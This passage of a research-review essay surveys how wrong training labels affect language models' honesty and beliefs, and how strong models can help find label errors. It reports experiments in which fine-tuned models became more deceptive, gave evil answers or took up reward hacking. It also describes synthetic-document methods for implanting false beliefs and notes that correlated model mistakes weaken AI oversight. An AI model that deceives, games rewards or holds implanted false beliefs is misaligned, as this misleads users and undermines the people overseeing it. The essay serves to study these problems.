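Test cases that supply the facts are also a problem for studying wrong labels. Ren and colleagues skip the first step of MASK for these cases because the prompt already contains the answer. In one, a travel company's assistant is told that Everest is the highest mountain and that its bonus depends on promoting the region around K2. Calling K2 the highest contradicts the prompt as well as anything the model learned in pretraining, so scores on these cases don't show specifically whether the model has become more willing to contradict its own knowledge.

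*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the experiments on four larger open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. Training on wrong answers made all four more dishonest, and subtle errors often had as large an effect as severe ones. The effect is therefore less likely to be limited to small models, but these results don't show how few wrong answers are enough to cause it.

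### Conversations with biased users

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a few biased users could make a model less honest. They had GPT-4o-mini play people seeking therapy and Llama 3.1 8B play the therapist. Some simulated users, such as a man with a history of alcoholism who felt an urge to binge, wanted support for harmful choices. The simulated users rated their satisfaction with the replies, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations of about 20,000.

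With no biased users, the fine-tuned model's deception rate on DeceptionBench was 27.9%. It was 30.5% when 10% of users were biased, 28.8% at 20%, 33.5% at 50% and 36.5% at 100%. The paper emphasises the result at 10%, but that increase is about five answers on a test of about 180 questions, and it was smaller at 20%. The increases at 50% and above are more convincing.

This differs from ordinary rating errors because the therapist model's instructions described each user's preferences and told it to maximise them. Its replies were already tailored to please users before anyone scored them, and fine-tuning taught it to do this without the instruction. A rater's mistaken belief about the brain would influence training much less, because the model would first have to produce the mistake unprompted.

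### Higher thresholds for harmful answers

Ouyang and colleagues found much higher thresholds when they varied the share of wrong answers in GPT-4o's training data, but they tested for harmful answers rather than honesty. Separate AI judges scored the model's answers in the subject it had trained on and its moral alignment on unrelated questions. An "evil" answer was one scoring 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of harmfulness. These are the results for programming and finance:

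| Wrong answers in training | Poor or dangerous code | Dangerous financial advice | Evil answers, obvious financial errors | Evil answers, subtle financial errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 51% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 49% | 72% | 22.5% | 38.9% |

The third column comes from training on obvious errors. It took fewer wrong training answers to increase bad answers in the trained subject than to increase evil answers to unrelated questions. When half of the financial training answers were obviously wrong, a tenth of the model's financial answers were dangerous, but it gave no evil answers elsewhere. When 10% of the training answers were wrong, its code was no worse than before training, when 4% of it was poor or dangerous.

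The share of financial answers rated "excellent" fell from 89% before training to 16% with 10% obvious errors in the training data, and to almost the same level (17%) with 50% errors. The study used the original GPT-4o as its example of 100% correct data and did not train a copy on correct answers alone. The drop may therefore reflect the style of the training answers more than their errors, which would make it weaker support for the paper's warning about small amounts of bad data.

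### Why the thresholds differ

Before training, Hu's models already gave many dishonest answers on supplied facts, while GPT-4o gave almost no evil ones. Suppose training doubles the odds of a bad answer in both cases. A rate of 50% would rise to 67%, which is easy to see, but a rate of 0.1% would rise to only 0.2%, which a test of a few hundred answers would usually miss. The same change in a model could therefore look like a low threshold on one test and a high one on the other.

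Ouyang's 10% mixture contained 600 wrong answers, six times as many as Hu's 1% mixture, so the number of bad examples doesn't explain the difference. How the wrong answers were mixed in may matter more. Ouyang's correct and incorrect answers covered the same subject, so the correct ones directly counteracted the wrong ones. Hu's bad examples were all medical, and most of the other examples were not. But in the experiment with poisoned fish recipes, the bad behaviour stayed close to the subject of the recipes, and Dubiński and colleagues found that the model trained on 20% poisoned recipes did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, so it is surprising that 100 bad medical answers would make a model lie about mountains and wind turbines.

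The models also differed. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Llama 3.3 70B lost ten points on MASK after training on risky financial advice. That is slightly less than the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and its control at a dose of 1%. The larger model may be more robust, or the gap at 1% may be partly noise.

Neither study establishes how many ordinary factual errors it takes to reduce honesty. Hu's bad answers were dangerous medical advice, and the financial errors in Ouyang's data were probably harmful too, since a model trained on them told a user to put all their money into high-risk stocks. A label that wrongly marks the 10% brain claim as true is unlikely to hurt anyone. The evidence suggests that a few percent of dangerous advice can lower some models' honesty scores, but it doesn't show whether a few percent of ordinary factual errors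 would do the same.

### The closest study so far

In their 2026 study of harmless wrong answers, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked what the model already knew before they trained it. For the experiment on single facts, they began with 20 events and used a probe to test whether the model represented the true outcome as true. Twelve events passed. The other eight scored far lower, and all of them had happened after the model's training data ended. With those eight removed, every remaining false answer contradicted something the model already believed.

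The study also had the control that Ouyang's lacked. For each subject, the researchers trained a copy of the model on the same number of correct answers, and for each news event, they trained one on answers to the same questions that gave the true outcome. These copies stayed near the original model's rate of misaligned answers. The main pattern, that misalignment increased with the model's disbelief in its training answers, also appeared in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 4 31B.

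The researchers came closest to testing honesty when they used persona vectors. After training on wrong answers, the model's activity on 50 neutral questions shifted most towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and shifted further as the answers became more wrong. But a shift towards "dishonesty" does not show that the model contradicted its beliefs. When the researchers applied the vectors to the training data, the dishonesty reading barely correlated (0.05) with later misalignment across the 20 datasets from all four subjects.

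The study can't show how many wrong answers it takes to reduce honesty, because its wrong-answer datasets contained no correct answers. A model wrote the mistakes on purpose, and the researchers did not compare predictable errors with random ones.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compared random errors with systematic ones, but measured accuracy rather than honesty. It used reinforcement learning with faulty automatic checkers. When the checker accepted a random 20% of wrong answers, a Qwen model solved 84% of problems on its first attempt. When it accepted every wrong answer that was close enough to the right number, the model solved 67%. For an OLMo model, the figures were 90% and 51%. The second checker may have accepted more wrong answers in total, so the pattern of the errors may not explain the whole difference.

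### A direct test

An experiment on realistic supervisor mistakes could combine the best parts of these designs:

1. Before training, ask the model a large set of factual questions several times in different wordings, and record which ones it consistently answers correctly.
2. Have people label the questions under ordinary working conditions, without telling them to make mistakes. Choose enough questions on common misconceptions that about 30% of the labels are wrong.
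3. Correct some of those labels to make versions with 10%, 3%, 1% and no errors. For each error rate, make a second version with the same number of wrong labels on randomly chosen questions.
4. Fine-tune several copies of the model on each version, using different random seeds.
5. Measure each copy's beliefs again, then apply pressure on unrelated subjects and count lies, honest answers and evasions separately.

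Every version has the same questions, so only the labels differ. The results would allow four main comparisons:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| All labels correct, against no fine-tuning | The effect of fine-tuning itself |
| Some labels wrong, against all correct | The effect of the errors |
| Systematic errors, against random errors at the same rate | Whether predictable errors do more harm |
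| Errors on facts the model knows, against errors on facts it doesn't | Whether contradicting a belief does more harm |

The last comparison needs extra training sets, with equal numbers of wrong labels on known and unknown facts. It would be the best check on whether detectable label errors are especially harmful to honesty.

A control with harmless but unusual data would also help. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, fine-tuned models on two preferences of this kind, one aesthetic and one scatological. About 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers to Betley's questions counted as misaligned, similar to rates others had reported after training on malicious data. So unusual training data may be enough to produce a small effect even when nothing in it is false.

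If the researchers also used probes to measure belief, they would need a similar control, because *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* found that even fine-tuning on unrelated data leaves a fairly strong signal that probes can detect.

The test also has to be large enough to detect a small change. For two models answering separate samples of *n* questions each, a standard approximation is

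n ≈ 2p(1 − p) × (2.8/d)²

Here *p* is the typical rate of lying, *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, and 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If *p* is 50%, detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 1,570 questions, slightly more than MASK contains. Hu's percentages for supplied facts are consistent with about 274 questions, enough to detect a difference of about 12 points. That is almost exactly the gap between Llama and its control at 1%. Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive, but adding questions can't remove the variation between training runs.

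Testing several error rates is necessary because more bad data doesn't increase bad behaviour on every question. Dubiński and colleagues found that misaligned answers to some questions were most common when an intermediate share of the training data was insecure code, and this pattern held across six training runs. Some of the pressure tests should also resemble the training questions, in case any dishonesty is limited to the subject of those questions.

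If systematic errors made the model repeat the supervisor's misconceptions but didn't affect its honesty on unrelated questions, the damage would be limited to imitating the supervisor. If they also made it lie more under pressure, and random errors did not, the model may have gone from saying what a supervisor expects to saying what an employer or customer wants. If both kinds of error increased lying, but only when the wrong labels were about facts the model knew, the more likely cause would be training the model to contradict its own beliefs.

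## When fine-tuning changes what the model believes

If a model has come to believe a wrong label, its answer is false but honest when it repeats that label, so MASK would not count the answer as a lie. Most experiments on wrong answers can't show how often models come to believe the labels, because they measured what models said after training, not what they believed. Experiments that deliberately changed models' beliefs provide better evidence.

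### Three ways to implant a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. They then compared three methods:

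- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one. The model's weights stayed the same.
- Direct editing: an algorithm called AlphaEdit rewrote particular associations inside the model, such as the link between baking cakes and 350°F.
- Synthetic documents: a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other texts consistent with the false fact. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

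The facts varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the data contained no record of what really happened. Others altered a recent event that the data covered. "Subtle" facts were technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and "egregious" ones contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

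The tests covered how widely the model used the fact, whether it defended the fact, and how it represented the fact internally. Leaving aside the egregious facts, the results were roughly as follows:

| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in indirectly related tasks | Usually | Much less often | Usually |
| Keeps to it when challenged | Often gives it up | Often gives it up | Usually |
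| An ordinary truth probe reads it as true | Usually | Less often | Usually |

The indirect tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In one challenge, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. This barely affected the models trained on documents. In a four-turn debate with another model, they often produced counterarguments that cited details from the invented world.

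Longer reasoning did not undo the implanted beliefs either. Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, kept them through up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and switched between the false and true claims partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but it still chose 450°F. Larger models accepted the false facts at least as readily as smaller ones, so size seems to give no protection.

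Training implanted the egregious facts less firmly. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Plausibility also affected the results of a stricter probe, which the researchers trained to separate implanted falsehoods from both natural and implanted truths. The probe flagged most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The models may still have believed the facts it flagged, because the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

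### How documents differ from labels

These results show that fine-tuning can change a belief, but the training used far more text than a factual label does. False beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or one to five million tokens about a single fact. If a labelled dataset contains the 10% brain claim in ten wordings and the developer trains the model on that dataset 50 times, the wrong verdict appears 500 times, but each verdict is only a word or two.

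The variety of the training documents matters as well as their number. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. In the least varied set, every document paraphrased the same description. The model still gave the false answer to direct questions about as often, but it used the false fact much less in related tasks. Short labels are even less varied than those paraphrases, so they could teach a model to answer "true" whenever the 10% claim comes up without changing the rest of what it knows about the brain.

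Training on invented conversations can also implant a belief, and it worked as well as training on documents when it covered both sides of the conversation. It worked less well when it covered only the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice and the one factual labels normally follow. The assistant's replies in these conversations, however, were long and full of reasons. In one, the assistant helped plan a course for apprentice chefs, called 450°F an established standard and explained the supposed chemistry. GPT-4.1 strongly accepted false facts after training on such conversations. A supervisor who writes a paragraph defending the 10% claim is therefore more likely to change the model's belief than one who only marks it "true".

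A model may not discount a label because its source is unreliable. Replacing well-known institutions in the documents with fictional ones made no difference. Slocum and colleagues also labeled each document, at the top, as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This notice weakened belief only in the egregious facts, although the model could easily tell, when asked, that the documents were untrustworthy.

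An instruction to pretend did prevent the model from believing the false facts. When every training conversation began by telling the model that the facts were false and that it must act as if they were true, the model gave true answers once the researchers removed the instruction. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role and left its ordinary knowledge alone. If so, a model that treats labelling as predicting its supervisor might also keep its own beliefs, and would still know the right answer when it dishonestly gave the wrong one. This is speculative, because a set of factual labels contains no instruction to pretend.

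The best predictor of which false facts the model would come to believe was the probability that the original model gave the false option in a multiple-choice question. It explained nearly 60% of the variation on most tests. People's misconceptions tend to sound plausible, and a model has often read them stated as fact, so it may come to believe a misconception more easily than a slip such as an obviously wrong date. This would make systematic errors worse in another way. But a strong model that gives the 10% claim very little probability should be harder to convince.

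### Belief after training on questions and answers

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues come closest to testing belief after training on ordinary wrong answers. In their experiments on single news events, they used a probe to measure how much of the true belief survived:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated text

Suppose the probe's scores average 2.0 for statements of the true outcome and 0.5 for statements of the false outcome, with a spread of 0.5. The surviving belief is then 3. If training moves the two averages to 0.8 and 1.2, the surviving belief falls to −0.8, and the false outcome now scores as more true than the true one.

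When the training answers described a coherent false world, the measure of surviving belief fell below zero for most events. More belief survived when the answers only asserted the falsehood. Both sets consisted of questions and answers of similar length, so the format doesn't protect a belief. The supporting detail in the answers, which bare labels lack, seems to matter more.

The results were harder to interpret when the training data covered a whole subject, such as trivia or cooking. On new questions, the models' written answers disagreed with their multiple-choice probabilities, and the truth probe gave a third result, separating right answers from wrong ones less clearly than before. The training data had not included wrong answers to these questions, so it is very unlikely that the models had come to believe those answers. A better explanation is that the models had learned to answer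 wrongly in general, which also disturbed the signal the probe measures.

### Labels that don't match the model's knowledge

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman presented a well-known argument about why models make things up, based on the idea that fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge mostly unchanged. According to The Decoder, he described a model's knowledge as a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning how to turn that graph into answers. If the model already knows that Star Wars is science fiction, training it to say so teaches it to report what it knows. If it has never come across the film *Solo*, training it to name that film as the Han Solo spin-off teaches it to answer without knowing. Training on incorrect answers can instead teach the model to withhold information.

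Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains why training a model on one unfamiliar answer could affect its other answers. Memorising the answer would do little harm by itself, but developers want models to generalise from their training examples, and generalising from this one means making things up. A guess stated as fact is dishonest even if it is right, because the model did not believe it.

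Leo Gao described the reverse case in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). A model that imitates someone who knows less than it does will discard its extra information and decide as badly as that person would. Developers may underestimate what it knows as a result. Goldberg gives a similar example, in which a model trained on another model's replies learns to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered. If this argument is right, a wrong label on the 10% claim teaches the model to set its own answer aside without changing what it believes.

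Readers of Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning usually adjusts the whole model, including whatever stores its facts. Slocum's experiments support this objection, since training on documents changed the model's knowledge. But the prediction about guessing doesn't require that knowledge to stay fixed, and it has since held up in an experiment that adjusted every weight.

In that experiment, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used Google's PaLM 2-S and questions about people, places and organisations. They first asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time, they recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, then sorted the facts into four groups:

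- Highly known: the most likely answer was right all ten times.
- Maybe known: the most likely answer was right some of the time.
- Weakly known: the most likely answer was never right, but at least one sampled answer was.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers was right.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it had started to get other questions wrong. The table shows accuracy on highly known facts that were not in the training data:

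| Training examples | At the best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The researchers summarised the effect across their training mixtures with a simple equation for accuracy on all new questions, in per cent:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

*K* is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and *U* is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. If half the examples are known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is about 40.6% when the model learns only the known half. It falls to 36.4%, slightly below the starting value, when the model learns the unknown half too. Training on unknown answers to one kind of question, such as "Where is this place?", could also make the model worse at other kinds, such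 as "Who founded this company?", although this effect was less than half as large.

Changing the labels on unknown facts to "I don't know" prevented the later fall in accuracy. At both stages, 61.8% of the model's answers were then correct, but it answered fewer than 60% of the questions. We would expect this from Schulman's argument, since the new labels matched what the model knew.

All of these labels were meant to be correct. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because many would have contradicted something the model knew, and they wanted to study how models learn new facts rather than how they revise old ones. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about detectable label errors. But their sorting method would put such errors in the unknown group, because it compares the model's answers with the label. If the model always answers that the 10% claim is false and the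 label is "true", none of its answers match. Wrong labels might also be slow to learn and do the most harm late in training, but nobody has run the same experiment with false labels to show this.

The fall from 95.6% to 55.8% also doesn't show that the model's beliefs changed. Gekhman and colleagues point out that the model may have forgotten the right answers, or may still have encoded them while stating something else, and their measurements don't distinguish the two. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes later work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. Such errors come from overusing an answer, which a model can do without believing it.

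### A changed belief or a consistent performance

If belief means whatever a model consistently treats as true, a model that never stopped pretending a false label was true would count as believing it. To tell pretending from belief, a researcher needs to test the model when it no longer has a reason to pretend, such as with a new audience, on a different task or after an explicit request to stop. A model that has only learned to repeat the label should then sometimes give the true answer.

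Slocum's comparison shows which tests can detect a changed belief. The prompted model was following instructions, and its stored knowledge had not changed, yet it used the false claim in related tasks and an ordinary truth probe usually classified the claim as true. Passing those two tests is therefore weak evidence that training has changed a belief. Challenging the model worked much better, because the prompted model often gave up the false claim, while the model trained on documents usually did not. When the researchers told a model to pretend to believe a false claim, it also answered direct questions as a believer would, but did poorly once they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning as well.

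A habit learned in training may be harder to interrupt than an instruction in a prompt. A model trained on thousands of wrong labels has no instruction to set aside, and it might keep giving the supervisor's answer when challenged even if it still represents the correct answer internally. Keeping that answer is therefore good evidence of a changed belief only if the same challenge exposes models that researchers have trained to give answers they don't believe.

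Training can also make tests of a model's beliefs less trustworthy. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept any statement placed between special tags, then rewarded it for acting as if the statement were true without mentioning the tags in its reasoning or answer. This made the model seem to believe the statements more on several tests, but the researchers warn that those tests became less trustworthy because the model had learned to do what the tests measured.

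The researchers therefore also used a refined version of the logit lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up in the model's middle layers. In a model trained on documents about one false fact, these words rarely came up when it discussed that fact, but they still came up for false facts it had not been trained on. This is useful evidence that the model believed the fact, because it shows that training had not simply stopped the method from working. It is not proof, since a model could repeat a falsehood automatically without representing it as true or false.

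Probes have a similar problem, because different probes can give conflicting results about what changed. In *Represented but misread*, the probes that classified negated statements perfectly before fine-tuning still did so afterwards. But a different probe, trained on simple statements, ranked the negated ones the wrong way round before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, the direction that separated honest from dishonest answers did not carry over to paraphrases of the same questions, so it is unlikely to reflect what the model believes about the facts.

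Another approach is to train the model further and see which associations it still relies on. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave models synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) as acceptable. The models came to describe it favourably, but when reinforcement learning then taught them to do it, they became broadly misaligned, as if they still associated it with bad behaviour. Telling models during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the misalignment. The documents worked more predictably when they added a new association than when they had to override an old one, as a wrong label on a known fact must. The experiment concerned a judgement about behaviour, so it would need repeating with facts.

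Current tests are better at showing that a belief has survived than that it has changed. If a model trained on the wrong label still gives the true answer when the question is asked another way, it has kept at least some of what it knew. But a model that gives the false answer every time may still hold the true belief, because the researcher may not have found a question that reveals it. On this evidence, a few bare labels seem more likely to change a strong model's answers than its beliefs, while a large and varied body of text written as if the same misconception were true could change both.

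## Using a strong model's disagreement to find wrong labels

If a developer corrects a wrong label before training, the model has no reason to repeat the falsehood or to start believing it. The hard part is finding a few wrong labels among thousands of right ones. By definition, the model can correctly answer any question with a detectable label error, so its own answers can show the developer where to look:

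1. Ask the model each question several times, in neutral wording, before it sees the label.
2. Flag the questions where it consistently and confidently disagrees with the label.
3. Have someone check each flagged question against evidence such as a textbook or research paper, without knowing which answer came from the supervisor and which from the model.
4. Correct the label if the evidence contradicts it. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, remove the label or give it less weight in training.

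A model that sees the label first may accept it, much as the chatbots in Richter's study missed myths presupposed in a teacher's request.

### How many disagreements are label errors

When a model disagrees with a label on a true/false question, one of them is wrong. Which one is more likely to be wrong depends on how often each makes mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the model correctly answers 80% of the questions with wrong labels and 90% of the rest. It then disagrees with 40 wrong labels and 95 right ones, so only about 30% of the 135 disagreements are label errors. If the model instead gets 98% of the rest right, it disagrees with only 19 right labels, and about 68% of the 59 disagreements are label errors. In general,

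share of disagreements that are label errors = e·r / (e·r + (1 − e)(1 − a))

where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong, *r* is the model's accuracy on the questions with wrong labels, and *a* is its accuracy on the rest.

With the more accurate model, a reviewer could find 40 errors by checking 59 labels. Checking 59 labels at random would find about three. The table shows how many wrong labels would remain, depending on what the developer does with the disagreements:

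| Response to disagreements | Model 90% right on the rest | Model 98% right on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 50 | 50 |
| Always adopt the model's answer | 105 | 29 |
| Remove every disputed label | 10 (of 865 left) | 10 (of 941 left) |
| Let a reviewer decide, who is right 90% of the time | about 24 | about 16 |

Always adopting the less accurate model's answer would double the number of wrong labels. Removing every disputed label leaves the fewest errors, and the model already agrees with the ten wrong labels that remain, so they wouldn't train it to contradict its beliefs. But removal discards every right label that could have corrected one of the model's own mistakes. Giving disputed labels less weight is a compromise, since they can still correct the model but influence it less.

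### Confident learning

Before language models knew enough to answer the questions themselves, researchers looked for wrong labels with models trained on the same labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, turned this into a general method, which Northcutt later used in the audit of ten datasets. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into parts. For each part, train a model on the other parts and record the probabilities it gives to each possible label.
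2. For each label, average the probability that the model gives it on the examples that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Count an example as a likely error if the model gives some other label a probability at or above that label's threshold. If several labels pass, choose the most probable.
4. Use the counts to estimate how often each label replaces each other one. Remove the likely errors and retrain, giving more weight to the classes that lost many examples.

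Suppose the model gives "false" an average probability of 90% on statements labelled false, and gives "true" an average of 70% on statements labelled true. A statement labelled true then counts as a likely error if the model gives "false" at least 90%, and a statement labelled false does if the model gives "true" at least 70%. The separate thresholds compensate for the model being more confident about one answer than the other.

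The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. This is reasonable for many image datasets, where people confuse a leopard with a jaguar more often than with a bathtub. For true/false statements, it would mean that a supervisor is equally likely to mark any false statement as true. Teachers are much more likely to accept the claim that people use only 10% of their brains than an obviously absurd one, so the assumption doesn't hold for misconceptions.

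Splitting the data stops the model from memorising the label it is checking, but the model can still learn a misconception that recurs in the other parts. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labelled documents, describes this problem. The dataset's creators never specified the boundaries between some categories, so the same mistakes recurred in the same direction. A model trained on the labels learned the mistaken convention and was confident in the wrong labels, and the auditors had to use human review to establish the error rate.

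A language model that hasn't yet trained on the labels doesn't have this problem, so it can disagree even with a mistake the supervisor makes every time.

### Language models as label checkers

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested this with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. They used four datasets in which each label records whether a short text is consistent with a source text. They gave each model four different prompts, averaged the probabilities, and compared the result with the original labels on 160 examples from each dataset. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed examples without seeing either answer. These are the results, with the last column calculated from the other two:

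| Type of text | Models disagreed with label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements that were label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact-checking claims | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

In one case, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text read "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 98%, and the experts agreed with the models.

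The more confident the models were in disagreeing with a label, the more often the label proved wrong. Above 95% confidence, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were errors. At lower confidence, the experts sometimes sided with the original label more often than with the models, but they still found some errors. Adding more models and prompts improved detection.

The choice of reviewer mattered too. Even the two experts agreed on only 76% of examples at first, and on 93% after discussing their differences. Agreement among ordinary online workers was barely better than chance. Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 38% had "inconsistent" as both the original and the corrected label. A developer who sends flagged labels to workers like these could end up with more errors.

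Nahum and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on training data whose labels they had changed automatically. Removing or reversing the labels that the larger models confidently disputed improved its performance by up to 4%. Reversing worked better than removing when confidence was high, probably because it kept more training data. Making the same changes to randomly chosen labels gave no such improvement, so the gain came from finding the right labels to change.

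These datasets test whether a model can compare two texts, which is easier to check than a recalled fact. But the method has also worked on specialised medical questions. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, a test in which models calculate medical scores from patients' notes. For the original labels, GPT-4 had extracted the patient details and scripts had calculated the scores. Some of the mistakes were systematic, such as those from a script that counted part of a coma score twice.

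The researchers had five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each score with web search and a code tool, without showing them the original label. They generally kept a new label only if at least four of the five agreed. By this standard, at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or had no answer the notes could support. Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases, mostly without seeing either label. Their answers matched Gemini's in 37 cases and the original labels in 10.

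Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3 8B, with reinforcement learning. They rewarded one for matching the original labels and the other for matching Gemini's. Both started at 28% accuracy on the physicians' 50 cases. Late in training, the first averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9%. The gap was smaller, at 8.7 points, on the wider test set, where the two sets of labels disagreed less often. Physicians didn't correct Gemini's labels before training, so replacing labels automatically can work when the original error rate is high and the new model is much better than the old supervisor. Doing the same to a carefully checked answer key would be much riskier.

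Other audits have found even higher error rates. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the examples it checked from two tests of translating English into formal logic. It also used a language model to direct reviewers to the examples most likely to be wrong, which greatly reduced the reviewers' work.

### Errors in replies that people had rated flawless

When the label is a rating of a long reply, a model's disagreement is more useful if it comes with a reason. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques that quote part of a reply and explain what is wrong with it. To get examples with known mistakes, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code. Other contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, caught far fewer of these bugs than the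 critic did.

The researchers then ran the critic on a large amount of ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had marked "flawless". Most of it wasn't code, although the critic had trained only on critiques of code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the reply alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" replies without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

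The critic found hundreds of real errors this way, but the two percentages don't measure its effect exactly. The 24% covers only replies that the critic flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted a persuasive but mistaken critique. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could replace some human biases with new, systematic ones.

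### Comparing strong and weak models

Using many models gives a developer another clue. On a hard question with a correct label, stronger models should match the label more often than weaker ones. If they match it less often, the label is probably wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven tests. They used a formula from educational testing for the chance that a model matches the label:

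P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the chance changes with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. *c* is the chance for a very weak model, and *d* is the chance for an extremely strong one. The researchers fitted the formula to each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0. They flagged the label if the second version fitted better.

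Of the 200 labels that this method ranked as most suspicious, 95% were wrong. Ranking the questions by how many models disagreed with the label gave only 73.5%, so it matters which models disagree as well as how many. However, GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong, after comparing the judgements of several strong models. Any mistake those models share would affect both the method and its score.

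Land and Bikel also found that many wrong labels came unchanged from older datasets. A random copying mistake can therefore end up in several tests, and a developer who draws training data from all of them will encounter it repeatedly.

### Errors that models and supervisors share

If the model makes the same mistake as the supervisor, they agree and nobody checks the label. In the example of 1,000 labels, the model missed ten of the 50 errors because it got those questions wrong too. Misconceptions make such shared mistakes more likely. The chatbots in Richter's study misjudged about a quarter of the neuromyths, so they would have missed about a quarter of the wrong labels from a teacher who believed every myth.

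Asking more models or adding labellers helps only if they make different mistakes. The same limit applies to asking one model repeatedly. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their five copies of Gemini could all misread a scoring rule in the same way.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how much models' mistakes overlap. It builds on an earlier score,

k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

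where the overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would overlap on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually overlap on 91%, *k* is 0.5, halfway between chance and complete overlap. The paper's own version also takes account of the models' probabilities and of which wrong answer each one chooses. It shows that models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have become more capable.

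The paper also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. So if a language model supplied the labels, a checker from the same family may accept them too readily.

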